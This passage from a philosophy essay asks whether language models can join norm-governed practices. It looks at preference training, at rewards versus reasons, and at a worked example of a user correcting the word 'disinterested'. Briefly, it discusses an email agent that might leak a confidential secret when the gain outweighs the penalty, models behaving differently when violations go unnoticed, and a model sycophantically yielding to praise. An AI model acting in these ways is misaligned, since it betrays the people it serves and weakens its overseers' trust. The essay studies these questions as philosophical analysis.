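Second-hand meaning doesn't bring a model any closer to initiation, just as a photocopier doesn't take part in writing the letters it copies. The dispute is about whether a model is a member of the community.

Asking about one practice at a time is more promising. Someone checking a proof is done once she has found the bad step and explained what is wrong with it, and a model can do that in one conversation. But someone who promises to check a proof next month has to be there next month and remember. So a model without lasting memory might take part in checking proofs while only seeming to take part in making promises. Similarly, a two-year-old can join in naming animals long before anyone would hold her to a promise.

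### Rewards and reasons

The stages of training should also be judged separately. Pretraining exposes a model to many reasons but doesn't hold it to any of them. Preference training may make the model capable of being wrong about the world, and not only about the next word. Millière and Buckner explain this kind of error with the example of a frog whose brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. We can say that the frog has made an error only if the response has the function of detecting flies, and a history of selection can give it that function. Predicting text seems a poor way to give a model's internal states the function of tracking anything outside the text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference training can do this by selecting states that help to produce what people want.

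But the frog never regards the bee as a mistake. A norm of this kind resembles Sellars's rule for clocks, which a clock can fail to meet but can't hold itself to. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann thinks preference training goes further and already brings models into some norm-governed practices. The paper replies that rewarding or punishing a model would be meaningless, which is the argument from stakes again.

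In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) raise an objection that doesn't depend on what matters to a model. They describe an AI agent that handles someone's email and negotiates a deal for him, and that has a duty not to reveal what is in the messages. A person who accepts that duty does not weigh the secret against the deal, because closing the deal is no reason to reveal it, though a threat to somebody's safety might be. They argue that a reward can express the duty only as a penalty for breaking it, and that a large enough gain will outweigh any penalty.

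Yet the girl with the cherries had also learned a trade-off at first, and she still came to share for better reasons. Baum and colleagues limit their claim to what the reward encodes and favours, and they allow that something more like a real constraint might emerge inside a trained network. Their argument shows that rewards alone can't explain how a model or a child gets from a trade-off to a norm, and in the girl's case, her father had also told her why she should share.

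Training on stated reasons at least resembles that part of her upbringing. Baum and colleagues note that it attaches no penalty to breaking a norm, so their objection about penalties doesn't apply, though they think the examples still show nothing about how the model behaves when nobody would notice a violation. Of the methods developers use now, this is the best candidate for a part of initiation. It would have to teach the model more than how to recite the reasons, and experiments with explained values have given mixed results on whether it does.

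### A user corrects a word

A single conversation can illustrate how the five tests would apply. A woman asks a current chatbot to describe a scene in court, and it writes that the judge "seemed disinterested" and looked out of the window. She tells it that "disinterested" is the wrong word.

If the model apologises and writes "uninterested", she has learned little, because preference training could have taught it to agree with whoever complains. But it might instead point out that many people use "disinterested" to mean "bored", and ask why the difference matters here. She explains that the piece is for a law journal, whose readers will take "disinterested" to mean "impartial" and so read her complaint about the judge as praise. The model then changes the word, and suggests "bored" to avoid the problem.

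She then asks for a sentence about a juror who is half asleep and another about a witness with nothing to gain from the verdict. If the model calls the juror uninterested and the witness disinterested, it has gone on correctly in new cases. Current models would probably manage this, but they may have learned the distinction from the many style guides that include it. A made-up rule would be a better test. For example, she could say that the journal uses "lapse" only for mistakes by officials, and then ask about a clerk who forgets to lock her own front door. Whether the model goes on correctly is an empirical question that anyone can test.

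For *mistakes*, she could say that "disinterested witness" is wrong too, and praise the model if it gives in, which is the equivalent of the uncle's sweet. Whether the model holds out is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between models, as it did in the cheating experiments. Accounts differ on what holding out would show. Ryle would look at how the model handled the next few cases. Someone who accepts the argument from stakes will say that the model was never treating anything as a mistake, even if it held out.

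In this conversation, the model also gave a *reason* and asked for one. Whether her reason made any difference to the model is again a matter of evidence. She could tell it that the journal's word list defines "disinterested" as "bored". If her reason guided the model, it should now accept its original sentence. For Fenoglio, though, no such result could show that the model was taking part in giving reasons, and Boisseau would have to say that it had not literally asked her anything.

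When the model resisted, it seemed to *question the rule*. But people have argued about "disinterested" for generations, so the model could have been repeating their arguments. The made-up rule would again be a better test. The model might object that an official who forgets to pay her private gas bill has made a mistake, but perhaps not the kind the journal has in mind. It couldn't have taken that objection from a style guide, because no style guide contains the rule.

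The verdict on *address* depends mostly on which account of initiation one accepts. The woman probably wants a better sentence and doesn't care whether the model becomes a better judge of words. If it keeps nothing from the conversation, she would have to correct it again next week. Its developers may address it differently, perhaps by explaining the values they want it to have. For Williams and Medina, it matters greatly whether people train a learner for a place in their practice. Ryle would think it matters much less, since his chess player learned by watching. Rödl would say that no way of addressing a model could turn it into a thinker if it wasn't one already.
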